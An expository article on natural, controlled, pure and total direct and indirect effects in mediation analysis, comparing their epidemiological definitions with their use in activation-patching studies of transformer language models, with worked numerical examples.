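# Natural and controlled direct and indirect effects in the mediation analysis of neural networks

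## Mediation analysis and interventions on language models

Mediation analysis is a part of causal statistics that divides the effect of one variable on another according to the paths the effect takes. Epidemiologists and social scientists use it to study drugs, exposures and policies. Since 2020, interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks produce their outputs, have also used it on language models. They use its terms to describe a common experiment called activation patching, in which they run the model on one input, replace some of its internal values with values recorded on another input, and measure how the output changes.

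### Direct and indirect routes

A mediation analysis needs at least three variables: a treatment, a mediator and an outcome. The experimenter changes the treatment and measures the outcome. The treatment affects the mediator, which in turn affects the outcome.

Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) gives the standard illustration. A drug causes headaches, and patients with headaches tend to take aspirin. The aspirin may act on the disease itself, or it may strengthen or weaken the drug. Here the drug is the treatment, aspirin intake is the mediator and recovery is the outcome. The drug affects recovery indirectly through aspirin and directly through every other route. "Direct" is therefore always relative to the chosen mediator. If the drug also changes how patients sleep, and sleep affects recovery, that influence counts as direct in a study of aspirin.

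An ordinary trial compares recovery with and without the drug, which gives the total effect. This is the right quantity for deciding whether the drug helps people who go on using aspirin as they do now, but other decisions require different ones. A doctor deciding whether to encourage aspirin during treatment needs to know how well the drug works when everyone takes a set dose of aspirin and when nobody takes any. A manufacturer hoping to remove the headache from the drug needs to know the drug's effect when each patient takes whatever aspirin he or she would have taken untreated, since people also take aspirin for headaches the drug didn't cause. To isolate the drug's effect through aspirin, one would withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin he or she would have taken while on it.

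Pearl's other cases show why it matters to separate direct from indirect effects. Some researchers suspected a birth-control pill of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also makes thrombosis more likely, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so the pill's total effect depends on how likely the women in a study were to become pregnant. Its direct effect is biologically more stable and carries over better from one population to another. In hiring discrimination, only the direct effect is legally relevant. An American appeals court held in 1996 that the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

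Direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if he is treated, and for whom the drug works only when aspirin is present. The patient recovers if he is treated. He does not recover if he gets the drug but his aspirin stays at the untreated level, which is zero, or if he gets the aspirin without the drug. The direct and indirect effects are therefore both zero, although the total effect is a full recovery, because the drug and the aspirin work only in combination.

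### A transformer as a causal graph

Most language models are transformers, which receive text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of the steps in between that most interpretability work now uses. The model first converts each token into a vector. From then on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from one position to another, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it. If x is the stream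 entering an attention layer and h₁, h₂ and so on are the heads of that layer, the stream leaving it is

x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + …

At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier components have added. A last step converts the final stream into logits. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

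A language model's computation can serve as a causal graph, a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from cause to effect. The prompt is the treatment, some number computed from the logits is the outcome, and any internal component can be the mediator. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that a neural network's computation graph is by definition its full causal graph, so the arrows are known, whereas an epidemiologist has to argue for each one. The researcher still has to choose the mediator, which may be a single neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, or a group of components.

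The prompt can affect a language model's output through paths that bypass the component chosen as the mediator. For example, a head in the fifth layer of GPT-2 small only adds to the residual stream, so the stream that enters the layer also passes straight on to the sixth. The layer's other eleven heads work in parallel on the same input and add their own outputs, and later components receive the sum. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, stress that the architecture guarantees such a bypass for every head and MLP. The "direct" effect of the prompt relative to one head is therefore whatever travels through the other 143 heads, the MLPs and the stream itself. No bypass exists when the mediator is the entire stream at every position at some depth.

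Components add their outputs to the residual stream, but the components that read from it are not linear. Before each layer, the model rescales the stream by a factor that depends on the stream's overall size. Attention heads pass their scores through a softmax, and MLPs apply a nonlinear function to their inputs. A head's effect on the model's output can therefore depend on what else is in the stream, much as the drug's effect depended on the aspirin.

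Researchers often measure the outcome as a logit difference, which is the logit of the correct next token minus the logit of a specific wrong one. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so 3.56 means that the model assigns "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The difference is positive when the right answer is more likely and negative when the wrong one is, so it also registers components that push the model towards the mistake. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices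 of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the measure partly because they found that the probability of the right answer alone can miss such components.

### One patching experiment

Activation patching is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation, among other names. Zhang and Nanda explain it with a pair of prompts about landmarks. The clean prompt, a, is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the corrupted prompt, a′, is "The Colosseum is in". "Corrupted" is only a conventional label, since the second prompt is valid and has its own correct answer. The outcome Y is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The mediator M is the output of the MLP in one layer at the last token of the landmark's name.

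The experimenter first runs the model on the clean prompt, about the Eiffel Tower, and stores the MLP's output, M(a). The second run uses the corrupted prompt, about the Colosseum, and the experimenter records its logit difference, Y(a′). The third run uses the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites the chosen MLP's output with the stored M(a). Earlier parts of the model keep their Colosseum values, while later parts recompute from a stream that combines values from both prompts. If the logit difference moves towards "Paris", information that distinguishes the two landmarks passes through that MLP. Zhang and Nanda divide this change by the gap in logit difference between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means no change and 1 means that replacing this one output fully restored the clean result.

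A score near 1 would not show that the MLP computed the answer. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the stored output comes from a run in which every earlier layer also processed the clean prompt, so it includes the results of their computation. The choice of prompts also limits the finding. Patching from "The Louvre is in" to "The Colosseum is in" can locate components that process the landmark, but not those that recognise the text as English or as a statement about a place, because these do the same thing on both prompts. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate components that track the language rather than the landmark.

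The same replacement also works in the other direction, by running the model on the clean prompt and inserting the MLP output recorded on the corrupted one. Researchers call this noising, and they call the first version, which inserts a clean value into a corrupted run, denoising. Y(a, M(a′)) denotes the outcome when the model runs on prompt a while the mediator M has the value it takes on prompt a′. Combining the two prompts with the two mediator values gives four runs.

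| | Mediator at its clean value, M(a) | Mediator at its corrupted value, M(a′) |
|---|---|---|
| **Model runs on the clean prompt, a** | Y(a), the clean run | Y(a, M(a′)), noising |
| **Model runs on the corrupted prompt, a′** | Y(a′, M(a)), denoising | Y(a′), the corrupted run |

Two of the cells are ordinary runs, because giving a component the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. This also provides a test of patching code, since inserting clean activations into a clean run should reproduce the clean output. The other two cells are states that possibly no prompt would produce. The same two ordinary runs can be used for every component, so testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 146 runs per prompt pair in one direction and 290 in both.

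For example, suppose the table gives a logit difference of 4 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. Denoising the MLP raises it from −3 to −2, a change of 1. Noising the same MLP lowers it from 4 to 1, a change of 3. If the MLP's contribution simply added to that of the rest of the model, the two changes would be equal. Instead, the MLP's effect is three times as large when the rest of the model is processing the Eiffel Tower.

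Anyone who reuses the result of a patching experiment needs to know whether it still holds when other components change. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, imagine a head whose replacement moves the logit difference by 0.5, and ask whether the head would still contribute 0.5 after a change to an earlier head. Researchers often build explanations of how a model performs a task from such single numbers, assuming that each contribution would stay the same. Patching one component at a time generally cannot test this assumption.

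### From epidemiology to language models

These ideas came to language models from medicine. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, asked when a study can separate the direct effect of an exposure from the part relayed through an intermediate variable. They found that randomising the exposure is not enough, and that randomising both exposure and intermediate is not enough either if the two interact to cause disease. The methods article *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* likens the paper's importance for mediation analysis to that of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* for evolutionary biology. Pearl (2001) credited Robins and Greenland with essentially the same criterion for a direct effect, gave definitions that hold in nonlinear systems, and extended them to any chosen set of paths. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in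 *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons as the intermediate variables. They changed "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" and measured how much of the resulting shift between "he" and "she" passed through particular neurons. They did the same for attention heads with other sentences. They also noted that models avoid the main difficulty of human studies, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug, but a model can process the same sentence under any intervention. Wang and colleagues generalised the approach in 2022 with path patching, which replaces a component's value only along selected routes. By 2026 mediation was also used to organise the field, in a survey by Mueller and colleagues that sorts research on the internals of language models by the kind of mediator each study uses.

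### Several quantities under one name

The borrowed term "natural indirect effect" refers to two different quantities. Pearl's version keeps the treatment at its baseline and changes only the mediator, as when a patient gets the aspirin without the drug. This is the change along the bottom row in the table of four runs. Vig and colleagues use Pearl's definition. *A classical regression framework for mediation analysis* uses the term for the change along the top row, where the patient takes the drug throughout and only the aspirin varies. Vaidyanathan and colleagues do the same, arguing that noising is the more common experiment, and note the conflict with Pearl's usage in a footnote. Some biostatisticians avoid the ambiguity by giving the two quantities different names. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls Pearl's version the pure natural indirect effect and the other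 the total natural indirect effect.

Mueller and colleagues use a looser definition of what they call simply the "indirect effect". It compares the model's output on some input x with its output on the same input when the mediator is set to an alternative value. Since x can be either prompt, the definition covers both rows of the table. It also covers experiments that belong to neither row, because the alternative value may be zero or an average over many inputs. The sign of the effect is inconsistent, since the survey's formula subtracts the patched output from the ordinary one, while its diagram does the reverse. With the invented numbers above, the formula gives the MLP an indirect effect of 3 if x is the clean prompt and −1 if x is the corrupted one.

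## Controlled, natural, pure and total effects defined

Every effect of a component or a prompt on a model's output is a difference between runs. Two effects that share a name can still differ, because they compare different runs. A small invented model makes the differences easy to see. Suppose the mediator's output is a single number m, and another number r stands for everything that the rest of the model contributes. The output metric is

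Y = r + 2m + 3rm

Both r and m equal 1 on the clean prompt a and 0 on the corrupted prompt a′. Separately, the rest of the model contributes r and the mediator contributes 2m. The term 3rm is nonzero only when both are active, as happens when a later component responds to a combination of two signals. The same definitions apply to real models, where activations are vectors with many entries and the function from activations to output is far more complicated.

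| | Mediator at its clean value, m = 1 | Mediator at its corrupted value, m = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean prompt, r = 1** | Y(a) = 6 | Y(a, M(a′)) = 1 |
| **Corrupted prompt, r = 0** | Y(a′, M(a)) = 2 | Y(a′) = 0 |

### Effects that the four runs define

The mediator's effect is the difference between two cells in the same row, where the mediator changes and the rest of the model stays the same. This difference is 2 in the bottom row and 5 in the top row. A direct effect is the difference between two cells in the same column, where the mediator stays the same and everything else changes.

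| Effect | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(a) − Y(a′) | 6 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) | 2 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) | 5 |
| Pure direct effect | Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) | 1 |
| Total direct effect | Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) | 4 |
| Mediated interaction | Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′) | 3 |

"Pure" means that whatever the researcher holds constant stays at its corrupted value, and "total" means that it stays at its clean value. The total indirect effect is therefore the mediator's effect when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt, which is different from the total effect. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect, and noising measures the total indirect effect.

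The pure indirect effect is the amount of clean behaviour that appears when only the mediator receives clean information. The total indirect effect is the amount that disappears when only the mediator loses it. Here the pure indirect effect is 33% of the total effect, and the total indirect effect is 83% of it.

### Two orders of change

A researcher can get from the corrupted output to the clean one in two steps, and the order of the steps matters. Changing the rest of the model first raises the output from 0 to 1, and changing the mediator then raises it from 1 to 6. In symbols, this adds and subtracts the noising run:

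Y(a) − Y(a′) = [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))] + [Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)]

The total effect is therefore the total indirect effect plus the pure direct effect, 5 + 1. Changing the mediator first raises the output from 0 to 2, and changing the rest then raises it from 2 to 6. This adds and subtracts the denoising run instead:

Y(a) − Y(a′) = [Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a))] + [Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)]

By this route the total effect is the total direct effect plus the pure indirect effect, 4 + 2. Whichever part changes second gets credit for the extra 3 that arises only when both have changed. This extra amount is the mediated interaction. It equals the total indirect effect minus the pure one, 5 − 2, and also the total direct effect minus the pure one, 4 − 1. Keeping it separate gives a three-way decomposition that doesn't depend on the order:

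total effect = pure direct effect + pure indirect effect + mediated interaction

6 = 1 + 2 + 3

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele published this decomposition in 2013. De Stavola (2014), in *Multiple Mediators*, points out that the two older splits differ only in whether they assign the mediated interaction to the direct or the indirect effect. The interaction looks equally like part of either effect, because it is zero unless the input changes both the mediator and something outside it.

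The choice between pure and total effects matters most when the treatment's whole effect comes from its interaction with the mediator. Pearl's patient, for example, recovers only when he has both the drug and aspirin. Both pure effects are zero, while the total direct effect and the total indirect effect each equal the whole benefit. Aspirin therefore mediates either none of the drug's effect or all of it, depending on which definition is used.

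An interaction can also be negative. If the invented model were Y = r + 2m − 3rm, the pure indirect effect would still be 2, but the total indirect effect would be −1. The mediator would raise the output on the corrupted prompt and lower it on the clean one. The total effect would be 1 + 2 − 3 = 0, so comparing only the two ordinary runs would show no difference between the prompts, and any "share of the total effect" would be undefined.

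Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) note in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that statisticians often treat this interaction as a nuisance, but they use three hypothetical medical examples to argue that it can carry important clinical information. In a language model, the interaction similarly shows whether the rest of the network amplifies or weakens a component's contribution when the prompt changes.

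For any output of the form Y = αr + βm + γrm, the effects have a simple general form. Let r and m be the values on the clean prompt and r′ and m′ the values on the corrupted one. Then

pure indirect effect = (β + γr′)(m − m′)

total indirect effect = (β + γr)(m − m′)

mediated interaction = γ(r − r′)(m − m′)

The interaction is zero if the mediator doesn't change, the rest doesn't change, or the output has no product term. In the invented model, the pure indirect effect equals the coefficient 2 only because r′ is zero.

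Whether there is a product term depends on the scale of the output metric. Suppose a logit difference equals r + 2m, so that the interaction is zero and both indirect effects are 2. The ratio of the two tokens' probabilities is then e^(r + 2m), which is 1 in the corrupted run, 2.7 in the noising run, 7.4 in the denoising run and 20.1 in the clean run. On this scale the pure indirect effect is 6.4, the total indirect effect is 17.4 and the interaction is 11. The model and the patches are the same in both calculations, so an interaction depends on the metric as well as the component.

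### Fixing the mediator at a chosen value

Natural effects use mediator values that the model itself produces on one of the two prompts. A controlled direct effect uses a value m that the researcher chooses and imposes in both runs:

controlled direct effect at m = Y(a, m) − Y(a′, m)

In the invented model, the controlled direct effect is (1 + 2m + 3m) − 2m = 1 + 3m, which is 1 for m = 0, 2.5 for m = 0.5 and 4 for m = 1. Without the product term, it would be 1 for every m.

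Pearl calls controlled effects prescriptive because they concern a policy that sets the mediator for everyone, and natural effects descriptive because they leave each individual's mediator at the value it would have had. If a patient needs both a drug and aspirin to benefit, but takes no aspirin when untreated, the drug's natural direct effect on him is zero. Its controlled direct effect is not zero if a doctor fixes the aspirin at an effective dose.

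For a single pair of prompts, the pure direct effect is the controlled direct effect at m = M(a′), and the total direct effect is the one at m = M(a). This is why the values 1 and 4 appear in both lists.

The distinction matters when a researcher averages over many pairs. Suppose the mediator's corrupted value is 0 in half of the pairs and 0.5 in the other half, and r behaves as before. The average pure direct effect is the mean of 1 and 2.5, or 1.75. Fixing the mediator at 0 in every pair gives a controlled direct effect of 1. Pearl shows that, in simple models without confounding, the average natural direct effect is an average of controlled direct effects, weighted by the probability of each mediator value at baseline.

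*Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) uses both kinds of direct effect to train networks whose predictions respect known causal relationships. In one example, a network predicts body mass index from features such as calorie intake, miles run each week and number of dogs. Owning dogs may affect body mass indirectly by leading people to walk more, but a network that treats this effect as direct will make mistakes. The mediators here are other input features, such as miles run, rather than internal components like attention heads. Kancheti and colleagues average the controlled direct effect over all the values the other features take, to avoid choosing one fixed value for them.

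Averaging the controlled direct effect over values of m requires choosing a distribution instead of a single value. In the invented model, the average is 2.5 with equal weights on 0, 0.5 and 1, but 1 with all the weight on 0. A report of a controlled direct effect is therefore incomplete without the value of m or the distribution used for averaging.

### Why there is no general controlled indirect effect

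To measure a controlled direct effect, the researcher fixes the mediator so that the input cannot influence the output through it. A controlled indirect effect would require blocking the direct route in the same way, but Pearl argues that fixing variables cannot do this in general. The direct route may be a single arrow from input to output, with no variable on it to fix. Fixing the input doesn't help either, because the mediator would then stop responding to it. *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects for Groups* likewise notes that controlled indirect effects have no general definition.

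Pearl's alternative is to send different treatment values along different routes. If a law forbids employers to ask about applicants' gender, and they have no other way of learning it, any remaining effect of gender on hiring must pass through the applicants' qualifications. The law deactivates the direct route without fixing anyone's gender or qualifications. Patching does something similar when it gives later layers a mediator value from one prompt and everything else from another.

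Switching the mediator between two chosen values while the prompt stays the same measures an effect of the mediator, but not an effect of the input through the mediator, so it does not give a controlled indirect effect. The result would be the same if the input had no influence on the mediator. On the clean prompt of the invented model, for example, raising m from 0 to 2 raises the output from 1 to 11, even though neither prompt gives m the value 2.

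Pearl's obstacle is weaker inside a transformer because a researcher can set every route around an attention head, namely the residual stream and the other heads. In the invented model, the researcher fixes r and lets m change from 0 to 1 as the input changes. The output then rises by 2 + 3r, which is 2, 3.5 or 5 for r = 0, 0.5 or 1. This rise is the pure indirect effect when r is fixed at its corrupted value, and the total indirect effect when r is fixed at its clean value.

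A researcher can define such a quantity for a particular component whose bypass they can observe and set. The definition isn't general, because it requires variables on the direct route, and many causal graphs have none. Even in a transformer, the researcher would have to choose a value for a whole vector at every token position, and no choice is obviously neutral.

### The four-way decomposition

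The pure direct effect can itself contain interaction. If the mediator is already active on the corrupted prompt, changing the rest of the model may amplify that existing activity, although the mediator hasn't changed. VanderWeele's four-way decomposition of 2014 separates this part by comparing the pure direct effect with a controlled direct effect at a reference value m\*. The difference between them is the reference interaction:

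reference interaction = [Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)] − [Y(a, m\*) − Y(a′, m\*)]

Replacing the pure direct effect in the three-way decomposition with the sum of these two parts gives

total effect = controlled direct effect + reference interaction + mediated interaction + pure indirect effect

*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* explains both interactions as changes in the treatment's direct effect when the mediator changes value. The reference interaction is the change in the direct effect when the mediator goes from m\* to M(a′). The mediated interaction is the further change when it goes from M(a′) to M(a).

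In the invented model the reference interaction at m\* = 0 is zero, because 0 is also the mediator's corrupted value. Suppose instead that the mediator has the value 0.2 on the corrupted prompt, with nothing else changed. The corrupted output is then 0.4, the noising run gives 2, the denoising run gives 2 and the clean run gives 6. The total effect of 5.6 has four parts:

- The controlled direct effect at m\* = 0 is 1.
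- The reference interaction is 0.6, because the rest of the model now amplifies the 0.2 that was there already.
- The mediated interaction is 2.4, because it also amplifies the mediator's increase from 0.2 to 1.
- The pure indirect effect is 1.6, which is what this increase contributes on the corrupted prompt.

Epidemiologists often describe the four parts as due to neither mediation nor interaction, interaction only, both, and mediation only. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* applies these labels to smoking, with the widening of venules (very small veins) as the mediator. The reference interaction there is between smoking and widening that would be present without smoking, and the mediated interaction is between smoking and widening that smoking causes.

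The study describes mediated interaction as a case where the mediator affects the outcome only when the exposure is present. This is too narrow, because interaction can also occur when the mediator has an effect both with and without the exposure. In the original invented model, the mediator has an effect of 2 when the rest of the model is at its corrupted value and 5 when the rest is at its clean value, and the interaction is the difference, 3.

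The labels also depend on the reference value. Applied to the original model, with a corrupted mediator value of 0, three choices of m\* give these results:

| Reference value m\* | Controlled direct effect | Reference interaction | Mediated interaction | Pure indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | −3 | 3 | 2 |

The mediated interaction and the pure indirect effect are the same for every m\*, because their formulas don't contain it. The controlled direct effect and the reference interaction do depend on m\*, and when one rises, the other falls by the same amount. When m\* is 1, the controlled direct effect of 4 includes 3 from the product term, so it isn't free of interaction. The labels make sense only when m\* corresponds to the mediator's absence. Zero has that meaning for the widening of a vein. An attention head with a zero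 output adds nothing to the residual stream, but this state may never occur when the model processes text, and later layers don't necessarily treat it as an absence of information.

### The portion eliminated

Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect gives what epidemiologists call the portion eliminated. It is the part of the input's effect that would disappear if one fixed the mediator at m for both inputs. Since the direct effect is what remains after blocking the mediator, it is tempting to call the difference "the indirect effect", but this is generally wrong. Writing out the subtraction and regrouping the terms shows what the quantity is:

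portion eliminated = [Y(a) − Y(a′)] − [Y(a, m) − Y(a′, m)]

= [Y(a) − Y(a, m)] − [Y(a′) − Y(a′, m)]

The first bracket of the last line is the effect of ablating the mediator to m on the clean prompt, counting a fall in the output as positive. The second is the effect of the same ablation on the corrupted prompt, so the portion eliminated is the difference between the two ablation effects.

| Ablation value m | Ablation effect on a | Ablation effect on a′ | Portion eliminated |
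|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Ablating the mediator on the clean prompt alone gives the portion eliminated only if the same ablation leaves the corrupted output unchanged. In the middle row, the ablation lowers the clean output by 2.5 and raises the corrupted output by 1, so the gap between them shrinks by 3.5, from 6 to 2.5.

The portion eliminated equals the total indirect effect when m is the corrupted value and the pure indirect effect when m is the clean value. At other values of m, it generally equals neither. In the four-way decomposition, it is everything except the controlled direct effect, so it includes the reference interaction. The reference interaction can be large even when the input has no effect on the mediator, which makes the portion eliminated unsuitable as a measure of mediation.

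Suppose that m is 1 on both prompts of the invented model, and r still changes from 0 to 1. The clean output is 6, the corrupted output is 2 and the total effect is 4. Both indirect effects are zero, since swapping two identical activations changes nothing. But fixing the mediator at 0 reduces the effect of the input from 4 to 1, so the portion eliminated is 3. The component carries no information about which prompt the model is reading, but the rest of the model needs its activation to respond fully to the difference between the prompts.

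The portion eliminated may well be the right quantity for predicting what would happen after deleting a component, but it is the wrong one for finding out whether the component transmits the information that distinguishes the prompts.

### Which effect is the "natural indirect effect"?

In the invented model, Pearl's natural indirect effect is the pure indirect effect, 2, and VanderWeele's is the total indirect effect, 5. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use VanderWeele's definition but credit Pearl for the concept. Readers who miss their footnote on the conflict may not expect the different formula in Pearl's paper.

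VanderWeele's usage pairs the total indirect effect with the pure direct effect, which has the practical advantage that the two always add up to the total effect, here 5 + 1 = 6. The study of smoking and stroke uses the same pairing but calls them the "natural indirect effect" and "natural direct effect". Pearl's natural effects are both pure, so their sum omits the interaction, and in the invented model they add up to 3 rather than 6. But Pearl's pair treats the mediator and the rest of the model alike, while VanderWeele's assigns the whole interaction to the mediator.

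The word "natural" indicates only that the mediator takes values it would have had on one of the two inputs. It does not specify the level at which the treatment is held, and *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects for Groups* allows either.

| Effect | Value | Pearl | Vaidyanathan and colleagues | *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure indirect | 2 | natural indirect effect | pure indirect effect | pure natural indirect effect |
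| Total indirect | 5 | no separate name | natural indirect effect | total natural indirect effect |
| Pure direct | 1 | natural direct effect | pure direct effect | pure natural direct effect |
| Total direct | 4 | no separate name | no separate name | total natural direct effect |

Comparing two published natural indirect effects therefore requires first checking which prompt the model was processing when the mediator changed. If a paper gives neither a formula nor a description of the runs, readers can't tell whether its number corresponds to the 2 or the 5.

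### Swapping the baseline

Pearl has no separate names for the total effects because he can express them as natural effects of the reverse change. Suppose the researcher relabels the prompts, so that a becomes the baseline and a′ the treatment. The pure indirect effect of this reverse change is

Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a) = 1 − 6 = −5

The pure indirect effect of the reverse change is −5, which is the original total indirect effect with its sign reversed. The total indirect effect of the reverse change is Y(a′) − Y(a′, M(a)), or −2, which is the original pure indirect effect with its sign reversed. The pure and total direct effects also swap and change sign. Pearl's theorem that the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change follows from this. In this example, 1 − (−5) = 6.

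Only the mediated interaction stays the same, at 3, when a and a′ are exchanged, because its formula adds the outputs of the two ordinary runs and subtracts those of the two patched runs. The labels "pure" and "total" depend on which prompt the researcher calls the baseline.

This limits how much one can conclude from the word "pure". Vaidyanathan and colleagues write that the pure indirect effect is "the causal effect that exclusively flows through the given component", whereas the total indirect effect, they say, also contains interaction. Their claim is correct in one sense, because in the denoising run only the chosen component brings in information from the clean prompt, and every route around it carries values from the corrupted prompt. The pure indirect effect is therefore a path-specific effect that travels only along the chosen paths.

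The same is true of the total indirect effect after relabelling. In the noising run, only the chosen component carries information from the corrupted prompt, and every route around it carries values from the clean prompt. If the first effect flows exclusively through the component, so does the second. In the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum example, nothing about the model makes either prompt the baseline. A researcher who used the Colosseum prompt as the clean one would report the other effect as the pure one.

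In medicine the baseline is often less arbitrary, because not taking a drug is a natural starting point. Some corrupted prompts are closer to this than the Colosseum prompt is, such as those that remove a piece of information without replacing it. For these prompts, the pure indirect effect has a clearer meaning, as the effect of restoring the information to one component alone.

Even then, the pure indirect effect depends on the rest of the model, because it is the component's effect while the rest of the model is in the state that the corrupted prompt produces. Suppose a different corrupted prompt left r at 0.5 instead of 0, while m still went from 0 to 1. The pure indirect effect would then be 2 + 3 × 0.5, or 3.5, although the component's output and the rule that determines Y are unchanged. The effect is the same for every state of the rest of the model only if there is no interaction,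 in which case the pure and total indirect effects are equal.

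## Which assumptions from human studies still matter inside a network

A researcher can produce the noising run, Y(a, M(a′)), in a language model by overwriting an activation. The equivalent for a patient would be to give him the drug together with the amount of aspirin he would have taken without the drug, but nobody knows that amount once he has taken the drug. Epidemiologists therefore estimate natural effects as averages over groups, which requires strong assumptions.

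### What a human study has to assume

*Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* lists four assumptions. Applied to the drug and the aspirin, they are:

- Nothing unmeasured affects both who gets the drug and who recovers.
- Nothing unmeasured affects both aspirin intake and recovery.
- Nothing unmeasured affects both who gets the drug and aspirin intake.
- Nothing that affects both aspirin intake and recovery is itself affected by the drug.

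Randomising the drug satisfies the first and third assumptions. The second fails if, for example, sicker patients take more aspirin and recover less often. The fourth fails if the drug disturbs sleep, and bad sleep both increases aspirin intake and slows recovery. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) sets out the usual convention, which treats the route from drug to sleep to aspirin to recovery as indirect and the route from drug to sleep to recovery as direct. Separating the two routes requires knowing how the same patient would sleep with and without the drug, so measuring each patient's sleep once isn't enough.

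*Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?* illustrates this difficulty in a study of cardiac arrest, where the mediator was the return of circulation. Heart rhythm may have been a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, but it was first recorded after bystanders had begun compressions, which may already have changed it. The study therefore presents its results adjusted for rhythm as a conservative lower bound, not as corrected estimates.

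Both publications equate the fourth assumption with cross-world independence. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, show that the two are not always equivalent. Cross-world independence means that Y(a, m) is statistically independent of M(a′) for every m, so how a patient would fare with the drug and a given dose of aspirin must be unrelated to how much aspirin he would take without the drug.

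Their example is knee surgery, with walking speed as the mediator and quality of life as the outcome. They imagine a gene that slows walking in people who don't have the operation and causes worse scars in people who do. The gene doesn't affect walking speed after surgery, because the joint is artificial, and without surgery it affects quality of life only through walking speed. It is therefore not a common cause of both variables in either group, but it links walking speed without surgery to quality of life with surgery.

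No experiment can test for such a link. Robins and Greenland noted that a test would require observing a person under one treatment, returning everything to its earlier state and then observing the same person under the other. A small invented example shows what goes wrong without one. Suppose there are two equally common types of patient, and nobody can tell them apart in advance. Treated patients of type 1 recover if their mediator is 1, and those of type 2 never recover. Treatment sets the mediator to 0 or 1 at random. Untreated patients never recover, and their mediator depends on their type:

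| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator of untreated type 1 patients | 1 | 0 |
| Mediator of untreated type 2 patients | 0 | 1 |
| True average of Y(a, M(a′)) | 50% | 0% |
| Estimate from the standard formula | 25% | 25% |

The standard formula takes the recovery rate of treated patients at each mediator value and weights it by how common that value is among untreated patients:

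average of Y(a, M(a′)) = Σₘ E[Y | a, m] × P(m | a′)

Here this is 50% × 0.5 + 0% × 0.5 = 25%, which is wrong for both populations. Every trial gives the same results in both populations, even one that randomises the treatment and the mediator together. The effect is therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine it.

Andrews and Didelez simulated the knee example with 327,680 combinations of parameters. When quality of life was a continuous score, the error in the natural effects reached about three standard deviations of the score's random variation. When it was a yes-or-no outcome, the largest error was 0.04, almost 70% of the true direct effect. Without assuming cross-world independence, the data for the yes-or-no outcome were compatible with any direct effect between −0.42 and 0.57.

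### Effects that need fewer assumptions

A controlled direct effect needs only the first two assumptions. The mediator is set to the same value for everyone, so the value it would have taken without treatment doesn't enter the calculation. In both populations above, a trial that randomises treatment and mediator would correctly find that treatment raises recovery by 50 percentage points when the mediator is 1 and has no effect when it is 0.

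Robins and Greenland proved in 1992 that natural effects are also identifiable without cross-world independence if the treatment's effect on each person is the same at every mediator value. But this condition rules out interaction between the treatment and the mediator, in which case the pure and total effects are equal anyway.

Another solution is to define the effects differently. VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins proposed randomised interventional effects in 2014, partly to handle cases like the sleep example. Each person receives a mediator value drawn at random from the values that occur under a given treatment, instead of their own value. In both populations above, giving treated patients random draws from the untreated values leads to 25% recovery, so the standard formula is correct for this new quantity. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes more generally that the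 same formulas hold without cross-world independence under modified definitions of the effects.

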